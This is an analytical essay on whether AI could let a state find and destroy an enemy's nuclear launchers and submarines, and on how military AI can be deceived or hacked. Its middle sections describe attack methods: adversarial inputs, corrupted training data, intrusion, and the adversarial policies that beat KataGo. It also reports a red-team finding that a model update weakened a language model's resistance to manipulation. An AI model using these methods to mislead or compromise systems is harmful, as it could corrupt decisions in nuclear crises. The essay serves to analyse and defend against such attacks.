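Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is may miss it, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. At an assumed 40 kilometers per hour, a launcher can be anywhere within 6.7 kilometers of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 20 kilometers after thirty. The area that could contain it grows ninefold, from about 140 to about 1,260 square kilometers.

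A mobile launcher can keep moving between its last sighting and the explosion. That delay includes the time needed to send the data to the ground, which the US Congressional Budget Office examined in *Alternatives for Military Space Radar*, and the time needed to interpret the data, reach a decision and reprogram the missile. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis which found that better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. An intercontinental missile then needs roughly another 30 minutes to arrive, by which time the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,500 square kilometers. Software that made retargeting instantaneous would halve that area. Shrinking it much further would require faster or closer weapons, or weapons that can receive new directions in flight.

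Launchers rarely have the whole circle to hide in. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, and only certain roads could carry it. A launcher that keeps to a single road could be anywhere on a 13-kilometer stretch after ten minutes and on a 40-kilometer stretch after thirty, so the extra delay triples the length of road to search, while the area of the circle grows ninefold. Software that identifies which roads and bridges can carry a launcher, and which routes the crews prefer, can therefore reduce how much a delay enlarges the search, even if weapons get no faster.

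RAND had already built a model of this problem that combined the limits of sensors and image processing with the speeds of weapons and the distances at which they can destroy a launcher. According to Geist and Lohn, the model showed that with a ten-minute flight, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover the area where one launcher might be. Attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers on the road would therefore take 594 of the larger warheads or 990 of the smaller, not counting any for silos or false targets. If the attacker fired from nearby, one or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher would be enough. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

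Better image recognition changes these numbers less than one might expect. A weapon that could find the launcher for itself on arrival would change them a lot, because most of the delay would no longer matter. Geist and Lohn thought such a weapon would need extremely sophisticated guidance. AI has more room to help with this final search than with any other part of the strike.

Attacks from close range would be possible only in windows lasting minutes, so an attacker would be under pressure to act as soon as one opened. A state that saw weapons suited to such attacks gathering around its borders might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep these weapons a certain distance from the launchers. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour takes 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers, and a launcher could move 44 kilometers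 in that time.

Distance limits would work best for weapons at fixed bases, where inspectors could check compliance. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched ballistic missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, but a navy cannot prove that its submarines are keeping their distance without revealing where they are. South Korea is also too close to North Korea to move its missiles far from the North's launchers, so it would have to give them up to comply with a distance limit.

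### Can launchers stay hidden?

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution has made hardened silos less protective by improving missile accuracy, and concealment less effective by improving remote sensing. They conclude that securing an arsenal is far harder than it used to be. According to Long and Green's summary, earlier work by Lieber and Press found that the odds heavily favored the United States in a first strike on Russia or China, partly because both countries kept their forces at low readiness.

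Accuracy helps less against mobile launchers than against silos. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press to argue that precise missiles would allow very low-yield warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could work against a fixed silo. Against a mobile launcher, a large warhead makes up for uncertainty about the target's location, so low-yield weapons would require much better tracking than the 475-kiloton ones in RAND's model.

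*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021) simulated fleets of radar satellites to examine how well they could track mobile launchers. It modeled the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's location and calculated how an attacker would distribute warheads across the possible locations. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the launchers' owner could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

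Radar can see at night and through cloud, but it has other weaknesses. The *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, published by the Stanton Foundation, attributes overestimates of what sensors can do to misunderstandings of these weaknesses. One of space radar's three modes detects only moving targets, so a launcher can evade it by stopping. Another has a narrow field of view, so it is poorly suited to searching a large area for a parked vehicle.

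The hiding side can exploit this by driving in short bursts while coverage is poor, stopping in tunnels or under bridges, and hanging nets over roads. It can also build decoys or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Even brief gaps matter when there are many launchers. If each of 100 launchers is out of view for a total of 30 minutes a day, independently of the others, two are missing on average and the searcher sees all 100 only about 12 percent of the time. An attacker could wait for a moment when all 100 are visible, but the launchers could disappear again while the weapons were in flight.

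If AI makes military hardware much cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the part of MacDonald's argument that rests on cost would be weaker. The recent growth in radar satellites also weakens it. *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar Future Technologies and Mission Concepts*, by Moreira, Krieger and colleagues, calls this growth a "golden age" and describes work on wider coverage, finer resolution and shorter intervals between passes. The argument from countermeasures is less affected, because even a larger fleet of satellites cannot see into a tunnel.

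A searcher could also combine radar with other sources. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles, but warned that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. Long and Green object that Li considered only radar in space and left out intercepted signals, ground sensors and stealthy drones. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, lists all of these as ways to find launchers. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, partly answers the objection by analyzing several kinds of remote sensing together, and still finds that crews can keep the missiles safe today by making simple changes to how they operate.

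The disagreement is about how well states run their forces. MacDonald says other scholars implicitly assume that states will operate their launchers badly. Some states have protected their weapons badly. Andrew Marshall of RAND, who knew the intelligence, wrote in 1960 that the Soviets kept no bombers on ground alert and needed six to eight hours just to load them. Most RAND strategists had assumed in the 1950s that Soviet planners had protected their bombers from surprise attack.

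States also have reasons to neglect concealment. Patrols are expensive, constant movement causes accidents, and a government may want to keep its nuclear missiles within easy reach. MacDonald makes a strong case that well-trained crews can keep launchers hidden once they have dispersed. But this argument gives little reason to expect launchers to survive a surprise attack in peacetime, when many are still in their garrisons.

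### Intercepted signals and the Scud hunt

The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 missile in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to target Soviet mobile missiles. Long and Green found that the program was meant to enable the United States to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Success would have reduced the damage from Soviet retaliation but would not have come close to preventing it.

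Much of the effort seems to have relied on radio signals. Analysts can locate a transmission received by several satellites, but only to within an area several kilometers across. The content of the messages can give a far more precise location. If a crew reports reaching a site by its code name, analysts who have already matched that name to a place on the map know where the launcher is. A launcher also travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their radio conversations may reveal its route. AI should be good at learning patterns in these communications, but it needs years of peacetime recordings, and a change of codes and routes could make many of them useless.

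How well the program worked is still secret. The National Security Agency's history of the period had two pages on the agency's contribution, but censors removed both. Some of Long and Green's other evidence comes from a Russian officer's account of reports in the Western press. Long and Green show convincingly that the United States invested heavily and probably had some success, but they don't show that it could have destroyed half the force.

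Long and Green consider the 1991 Gulf War a misleading comparison, though skeptics often cite it. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missile launchers without a single confirmed kill, but American intelligence had not mapped the hiding places beforehand, and pilots had no reason to take great risks over an inaccurate conventional missile. They were also dropping conventional bombs, which must land much closer to a target than a nuclear warhead to destroy it. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and harder to spot.

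Iraqi crews also communicated by landline and courier, which left American receivers little to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force could operate this way, because its crews would be isolated and slow to retaliate unless their government had given them authority in advance to launch under stated conditions (predelegation). A government that expects an attack may still accept this serious drawback, and its launchers would then be harder both to find and to control.

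The United States has much better tools than it had in 1991. The RQ-170 stealth drone can carry video cameras, and reportedly signal receivers, over enemy territory. A system developed for the war in Iraq combines intercepts from ground stations, aircraft and satellites almost immediately. Ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks can detect passing vehicles. These sources could give AI the overlapping data it needs, and a drone that stays overhead can watch a launcher between satellite passes. But the drone has to survive there, and an RQ-170 crashed in Iran in December 2011.

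### Searching the ocean

Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers. Active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes, but the pulses also warn the submarine that someone is searching. The sea distorts sound, and commercial shipping is adding to the background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, they sometimes collide with each other.

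Making submarines quieter greatly reduces the area that each microphone can cover. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A submarine that makes a hundredth as much noise can therefore come ten times closer before a microphone detects it, which shrinks the area covered to a hundredth. AI can recover some of that area by separating faint signals from background noise. If it can recognize a sound at a quarter of the intensity previously needed, it doubles the range and quadruples the area, but coverage is still only 4 percent of what it was before the submarine became quieter.

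Magnetic detectors measure how a submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. The distortion fades with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive has only ten times the range. They are more useful for confirming a submarine's position than for searching an ocean.

Underwater drones could bring sensors closer to the submarines. If each drone could detect a submarine within 10 kilometers, covering 20 million square miles of ocean at once would take about 165,000 drones. Most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without risking discovery. A navy would need far fewer if the drones waited outside enemy ports and followed each submarine as it left. But the enemy guards those waters, and the drones would have to keep up for weeks. Better AI would let them navigate and follow a target without human help, but they would still be limited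 by their batteries and by how poorly radio signals travel through seawater.

AI's most promising use in this search is probably combining weak evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and intelligence reports. The submarines' owners would respond with jamming, decoys and underwater sensors of their own. In a recent paper cited by Winter-Levy, the analyst Tom Stefanick works through many of these moves and countermoves. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

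### Looking for submarines from space

Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could build enough satellites and drones to find submarines in large numbers. Some satellites would use radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines. Others would find even stationary submarines with lidar, which measures distance using pulses of laser light. Drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites had found. The United States already plans a constellation of radar satellites, with the first launch in 2028.

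Radar penetrates only a centimeter or so of seawater, so it can detect a submerged submarine only by the submarine's effect on the surface. A moving submarine makes waves much as a ship does, but they weaken rapidly as the submarine goes deeper. In the standard theory, depth reduces the height of the longest waves by a factor of e^(−gd/U²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the submarine's depth and U is its speed. For a submarine 50 meters down at 10 meters per second (about 20 knots), this factor is less than 1 percent. At 100 meters and 5 meters per second, it is about one part in 100 million billion.

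Submarines can leave other traces. For example, one that disturbs the boundary between warm and cold water may change the pattern of ripples on the surface far above it. Such traces depend on how the water is layered, and wind can hide them, so radar that works in all weather cannot necessarily find submarines in all weather. Pimpale acknowledges that wakes are detectable only in certain conditions. Missile submarines have little need to hurry, so their commanders can usually slow down or go deeper to avoid detection.

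Lidar needs clear skies, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the earth at any time. Pimpale writes that some lidar frequencies can detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, which includes typical operating depths. In clear ocean water, light might fade by 3 percent per meter. Only about one photon in 200,000 would then survive the 400-meter round trip to a submarine 200 meters down. If the light faded by 6 percent per meter, fewer than one in 50 billion would survive. The satellite would catch only a tiny fraction of the surviving photons, since reflected light spreads out on its way back to orbit. Lidar is therefore a more plausible threat to shallow submarines in very clear water than to missile submarines in general.

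A single sighting is also of limited use. A submarine moving at 10 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 60 kilometers six hours later, an area of about 11,000 square kilometers. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily and that consistent tracking would depend on underwater drones, which face the endurance and communication problems already discussed.

Judging by the detection methods now known, Stefanick's forecast is more convincing, at least for submarines with careful crews. Its weak point is that it covers 20 years. Winter-Levy allows that AI might invent a detection method nobody has anticipated, which is hard to rule out over such a long period. Building a working sensor network based on such a discovery would still take time.

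### The years when the United States could follow Soviet submarines

The United States has had a large advantage in this search before. The first Soviet missile submarines of the Hotel and Yankee classes carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States.

The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. This bends sound waves back toward the layer where they travel slowest, so they can cross hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS used this layer to estimate where a Soviet submarine was. A quiet American submarine then followed it, sometimes for the whole patrol. If the American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet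 one again. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with submarines they were trailing. Some accounts call these years the "happy time" of the American submarine force.

The advantage shrank in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class. These submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect them. Those waters were also too shallow for the ocean layer that carries sound over long distances. The Deltas were still fairly loud, so the longer range of their missiles did more to hide them than their engineering did.

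The US Navy adapted by towing long lines of microphones behind ships, developing temporary sensor networks, and reportedly tapping Soviet undersea cables. Its submarines could still follow a Delta if they caught it leaving port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled feeling "very comfortable" that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

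Nobody tested that confidence, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point. Winter-Levy says that the navy's advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. The episode still weakens the case that submarines are invulnerable, because the navy was following submarines that many civilian experts believed were invulnerable. AI could create a similar period of vulnerability if it improved how navies process the sounds they already record. The submarines' owners might then need years to make them safe again by building new missiles or submarines.

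### Why some arsenals are easier to find

American submarines can reach huge areas of ocean from both coasts without passing through the kind of narrow waters that exposed Soviet submarines to detection. But the United States has no mobile land-based missiles, so the survival of its nuclear force depends heavily on its submarines. Britain's nuclear force consists entirely of submarine-launched missiles, and it may have only one missile submarine on patrol. An adversary could therefore threaten Britain's deterrent by finding that one submarine, without being able to detect submarines throughout the ocean.

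Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home. This gives searchers a smaller area to cover, but lets the two countries protect it with ships, aircraft and underwater sensors. Both countries also have mobile launchers spread over large territories with strong air defenses. Long and Green suggested that a stealthy drone might avoid China's heavily defended coast by flying from Afghanistan across northern Pakistan. American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so that route would now be much harder to use. An attacker would also have to deal with Russia's mobile launchers and submarines at the same time.

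Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed, so a tracking system that achieves little against Russia might seriously threaten one of them. North Korea has fewer launchers and less territory to hide them in, and its weaker air defenses might let drones watch the roads continuously. Missiles fired from South Korea would also arrive within a few minutes, and RAND found in its model that conventional weapons might be viable at such short flight times. Long and Green counted Pakistan among the countries where American drones might be able to follow mobile missiles in real time. India is much closer to Pakistan's launchers, but it would need comparable surveillance to exploit the short flight times.

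The search for mobile launchers was once mainly an American project, but *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in it. American forces now have to hide launchers too. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) examines whether new US Army and Marine Corps units could keep their mobile launchers hidden from China's military. The units' main purpose is to threaten ships, but they face the same problem of staying hidden as a nuclear missile crew, and what China learns from looking for them could also help it find nuclear launchers.

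## Deceiving and hacking military AI

A crew can hide its launcher to keep it out of the enemy's data, or it can let the enemy collect data and make that data misleading. "Fooling the AI" covers several quite different methods, and for nuclear forces the most important difference between them is how much access each requires.

### Four methods of attack

Decoys and concealment change what sensors record. A crew can cover a launcher with netting or park a dummy beside the road. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an amplified underwater speaker. Tricks like these are much older than AI, and they can fool human analysts too.

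Manipulated inputs exploit the way a particular trained model processes data. In the standard demonstration, researchers change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program assigns it to whatever category the researchers chose. A launcher crew would find this harder because it controls how its vehicle looks but not the weather or the satellite's camera. Geist and Lohn add that deceiving an AI adviser might mean moving forces in a specific pattern or releasing certain statements in a certain order.

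Attackers can compromise a model during training by corrupting the data it learns from. An insider or a hacker might replace some of the examples, or a state might plant false ones in public datasets that it expects its rival to use. A state can also mislead a rival's model through its own behavior. If its launchers leave their garrisons every spring for a harmless exercise, a model trained on data from those years may classify a later spring departure as routine even when it isn't.

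Intrusion means breaking into the computers themselves. An intruder can alter data before they reach the model or results before they reach an officer's screen, so even a model that makes no mistakes would not prevent this.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and concealment | None to the rival's computers | A closer look, or a different kind of sensor |
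| Manipulated inputs | None in principle, though a copy of the model helps a lot | Retraining on known tricks; comparing several sensors |
| Corrupted training data | The data or their sources, or just years of misleading behavior | Checking where the data came from, then retraining |
| Intrusion | The network, an insider or a supplier | Isolating the network and removing the intruder |

An attacker can combine these methods, for example by stealing a copy of a model and testing manipulated inputs on it until one works. Participants in RAND's Arlington workshop suggested defeating tracking AI more bluntly, by attacking its sensors and communications rather than its software.

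### Superhuman programs that lose to odd strategies

AI has become far more capable but can still be fooled by manipulated inputs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes neural networks such as image classifiers as sensitive to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Newer versions are not always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one leading language model resisted manipulation better than its predecessor, but that a minor update then made it less resistant than that predecessor. Public research reveals little about classified target-recognition software, which may have better defenses or may just have faced fewer attackers.

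Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest example of systems that are both superhuman and easy to exploit. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Yet in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, which is stronger than AlphaGo, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it plays so badly that amateurs easily beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is, and the attacker captures the ring. Amateurs easily learn to avoid this mistake.

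*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to add positions from the ring attack to the program's practice games. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, using 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and it won 91 percent of its games with an unrelated trick in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. After the developer added examples of the newer attacks as well, another version of the ring attack won 56 percent of its games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

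The second repair was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of KataGo's computing power, still won 81 percent of its games. Its win rate fell to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as much, so the repair did some good. But an attacker with more training won 42 percent of its games even when KataGo searched 128 times as much.

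For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different neural network design that might not have had the same blind spot. The program lost 78 percent of its games against an adapted ring attack.

The attackers in the Go experiments could feed KataGo's network any position they liked and see the response, whereas a state trying to deceive a rival's nuclear systems would get almost no feedback from the rival's tracking or warning software. The original attacker won only 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer program until Tseng and colleagues retrained it on that program. A military planner who can practice only on a substitute for the enemy's software may be in much the same position as the attacker before its retraining.

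In other respects, Go should be easier to defend than a military system, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and both players see the whole board. Tseng and colleagues reason that if superhuman programs are exploitable even under these conditions, making AI robust in the open world will probably be even harder. But a tracking system has one protection that KataGo lacks. It can compare radar images with intercepted signals, so a trick would have to work on both.

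Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A trick is therefore most valuable before the enemy has seen it, so a state has good reason not to test it where the enemy might notice.

### When deception calms a crisis and when it invites an attack

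A state hiding launchers can benefit from deception that works only some of the time. Suppose it has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and the enemy's software can't tell them apart. At three warheads per target, the enemy needs 1,500 warheads instead of 300. Software that correctly rejects 90 percent of the decoys would cut this to 420. But if it also rejects 5 percent of the real launchers, five survive the attack. The enemy could set the software to reject fewer targets so that it doesn't miss those five, but would then have to hit more decoys.

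Confidence in such decoys can make a frightened government less willing to strike first. In the earlier crisis model, a rival's tracking system lowered the vulnerable side's threshold for striking first from an 80 percent chance of enemy attack to 50 percent. If the vulnerable side trusts its decoys, its threshold returns to 80 percent, even if the decoys are useless. The tracking system's owner keeps its threshold of 40 percent until it, too, realizes that many of its targets may be fake.

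The hiding side therefore has to decide how much to reveal. It can announce that it has hundreds of decoys without saying which vehicles they are, and the decoys will still work. But if it reveals a weakness in the enemy's image-recognition software, the enemy can retrain the software, as KataGo's developer did after the first attack. Keeping the weakness secret may reassure the side that found it, but it can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, so decoys seem better than software attacks for preventing war.

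A state that thinks it can deceive an enemy's early warning has more reason to strike first. Geist and Lohn imagine a state that thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the enemy's AI will classify as safe. Suppose that a state striking first loses 80 if the enemy's warning works, because the enemy can then launch before the missiles land, and 40 if it fails. If the state is 90 percent sure of the trick, it expects to lose 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80, or 44. If it would lose 100 by being struck first, the probability of an enemy strike above which it expects to lose less by attacking falls from 80 to 44 percent, though it will still lose 80 if the trick fails.

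This temptation should be weak against a state with submarines at sea, since they can retaliate even if no one sees the attack coming. It is stronger against a state that relies on launching vulnerable silo missiles before they are hit. But the attacker would still have to deceive every sensor that could reveal the attack, whereas a launcher crew hiding from a tracking system benefits from each decoy that works. Deceiving a tracking system is therefore much more realistic than deceiving a warning system, but overconfidence in either can affect what a government does.

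Both sides can overestimate their ability to deceive each other. If each wrongly trusts its decoys, both may stay calm even though each could destroy most of the other's launchers. The situation becomes dangerous when one of them discovers that the decoys don't work. If each wrongly believes it can blind the other's warning system, both are more willing to attack, and each underestimates the risk of being attacked because it doesn't know that the other is equally confident.

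A mixed case could be worse. Suppose one side trusts its decoys and leaves its real launchers in their garrisons. The other side sees the real launchers, believes it can hide its own missiles from the enemy's warning system, and attacks. The warning system detects the attack, and the first side fires before its launchers are destroyed. Both governments relied on deceptions that failed, and neither had a good way to find this out beforehand. They could properly test a deception only against the rival's real system, and a rival that sees through a trick has a strong reason to pretend that it worked.

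### Does AI favor the side that hides?

In the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI will help states deceive each other more than it helps them find each other's weapons. Many analysts have expected the opposite. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, cites several who fear that AI will expose launchers and submarines by combining data from many sensors. The expectation is older than modern AI. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. That period is over, and well-trained crews can still hide mobile launchers.

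Geist gives two reasons to think such predictions will keep failing. One is that data can be false. Enemy agents plant disinformation and sensors break, so analysts need some theory about which reports to ignore. More data cannot simply supply that theory, because the new data may be false too.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it grows. Many different situations on the ground could explain the same set of sensor reports. If 20 vehicles might each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million combinations, rising to about a trillion with 40 vehicles. Additional reports rule out some combinations but also have to be checked against everything else. Geist argues that the required computing can grow faster than any state can supply it. An attacker also needs the answer before the launchers move.

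Lin admires the argument but notes two ways around it. The results from complexity theory concern the worst cases, and a commander may face only easier ones. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than the best one. The first point helps an attacker less than it seems to, because the enemy will try to create hard cases. Approximate answers are more useful for limiting damage than for a disarming strike.

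Geist's case seems strongest where it depends less on theory. A state knows the weaknesses of its own launchers better than anyone and can run simulated attacks on its forces to see which countermeasures work. An attacker must plan without knowing those countermeasures. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side hiding its launchers. Lin adds that earlier weapons followed a similar pattern. When radar exposed bombers, for example, air forces responded with jamming, low-altitude flight and chaff (material that creates false radar echoes).

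AI could also automate the deception. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his "fog-of-war machines" as systems that combine methods such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that such machines might preserve nuclear deterrence by making attacks on hidden forces less reliable. Geist is cautiously hopeful about this and titles the book's conclusion "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism".

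Even if Geist is right about launchers, a world full of deception might not be stable. The same machines that hide a retaliatory force can hide preparations for an attack. They could also make it harder to end a crisis. A government that pulls its missiles back wants its rival to believe it, but a rival that has learned to distrust its sensors may suspect that the departing missiles are dummies. Lonergan calls opacity a "fundamental confounder of deterrence" because it makes capabilities and intentions harder to judge. A small nuclear power may also lack the money or territory for convincing decoys. Geist's thesis is a good reason to doubt that AI will let anyone disarm Russia or China, but a weaker reason to expect fewer or calmer crises.

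### Wars that third parties could start

The deceiver may not be a party to the war. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry then said that the report was fictitious. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses the incident to revive the Cold War idea of a catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. The original fear was that a small or new nuclear power would do this to the United States and the Soviet Union.

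Johnson argues that the idea deserves more attention now because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could spread false information during a crisis, when leaders have too much to read and tend to judge quickly and intuitively. It could also attack early-warning satellites and radars. Johnson thinks such an attack is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but that AI will make it easier.

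The Pakistani case supports only part of this argument. It shows that a senior official can react in public to a crude fake without checking it. But the reaction was a message on Twitter, and a simple denial ended the matter. No catalytic nuclear war has happened. To start one, a third party would have to deceive more than one official and keep the deception going while both governments investigated.

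A third party would be much more likely to provoke a first strike in a crisis that was already serious. Suppose a leader would strike first only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 80 percent, and currently puts it at 2 percent. A fake video is unlikely to raise the estimate that far. But if months of tension and a new tracking system have lowered the threshold to 40 percent and raised the estimate to 35 percent, a few false reports might be enough. Denials would also be less convincing at that point, because an enemy that really was about to attack would also deny it.

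This problem gets worse as fakes improve, even if no one believes them. If leaders learn that any recording may be false, they may also dismiss a genuine message from the other side. Direct communication through channels that both governments can authenticate would help. It would help less against false data in one government's own warning system, which the other government cannot see.

### Breaking into nuclear command systems

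An attacker who gets inside nuclear command and control could try to send a false order, block a real one, or alter the information that leaders see. According to Lonergan, AI can automate steps in a cyberattack, such as gaining access to a network and avoiding detection, and can increase the speed and scale of both attack and defense.

AI has recently become very good at finding software flaws. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes two cases from that fall. AI helped detect sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs websites worldwide. The security company Calif then used AI to help find a bug in Java, which many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and on November 17 American authorities urged organizations to install it immediately.

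These discoveries do not mean that AI can break into a nuclear command system. Anyone can obtain and study PHP and Java, but the programs and networks that carry nuclear orders are secret. Secrecy also means that fewer friendly researchers have looked for flaws in them, though their owners can now use AI to do so. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the United States is making some progress in using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, although nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon compared with planning and intelligence analysis.

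Defenders can examine their own code before an enemy sees it, but they have to repair every important flaw, and an attacker may need only one. The defenders' AI also adds to the software they have to protect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. NTI wants every nuclear state to conduct independent reviews that look for such weaknesses.

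Nuclear states already have safeguards against intrusion. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups several of them under two headings. "Integrity of command" ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, partly through cryptographic authentication. "Containment" limits the damage if an attacker takes over one part of the system. Authentication is a strong defense against false orders, but it doesn't help if real orders never reach a commander, or if a president gives an authenticated order based on false data.

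Redundancy helps more with blocked orders. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of disabling each of three communication channels. If the channels are independent, the chance of disabling all three is one in a thousand. But if all three also have a 5 percent chance of sharing an exploitable flaw, the total rises to about 5 percent, and a fourth channel with the same software would barely reduce it. This is why Torges stresses avoiding a single shared vulnerability. AI that finds flaws in widely used software makes it more valuable to run different software on each channel, since one discovery can expose many systems.

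A state that finds an intruder in its network during a crisis might also mistake a spy for a saboteur, because reading messages may require much the same access as shutting the network down. The danger grows if nuclear and conventional forces share networks. Lin notes that senior American officers have called for seamless integration of the two, which could lead an enemy preparing for a conventional war to break into nuclear systems unintentionally.

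### Repairs that cause outages

Rushing to fix flaws that AI has found is itself dangerous. On November 17, 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communications went offline. The agency said the outage occurred during scheduled routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed repairs made after the PHP warning, saying they had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. Other outages that month included failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were connected or resulted from a cyberattack, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure.

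So AI did not attack these systems, and only some of the outages have a known link to flaws it found. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the NSA have made that link. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Careful testing reduces this risk but may not remove it. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing months earlier.

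A failed repair at a bank means delays and angry customers, but if one silenced a nuclear communications network during a crisis, officers might think an attack had begun, since an attacker would want to cut communications first. Leaving a known flaw in place would be dangerous too, because an enemy with similar AI might already have found it. A government can make it less likely that every channel will fail together by repairing one at a time and confirming that it works before starting on the next, but the last channel stays exposed the longest.

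## False alarms and the people who check them

The best-documented nuclear false alarms came from a computer test, a faulty chip and a satellite system that reported nonexistent missiles, not from enemy deception. Each time, people decided that the machines were wrong. AI could make such alarms rarer, but it could also make people less likely to recognize the ones that remain as false.

### From a missile launch to a warning

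Early warning combines two kinds of sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile minutes later, once it comes into view. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this combination a critical feature of the American system. Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so the radars can confirm or contradict the satellite data. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less.

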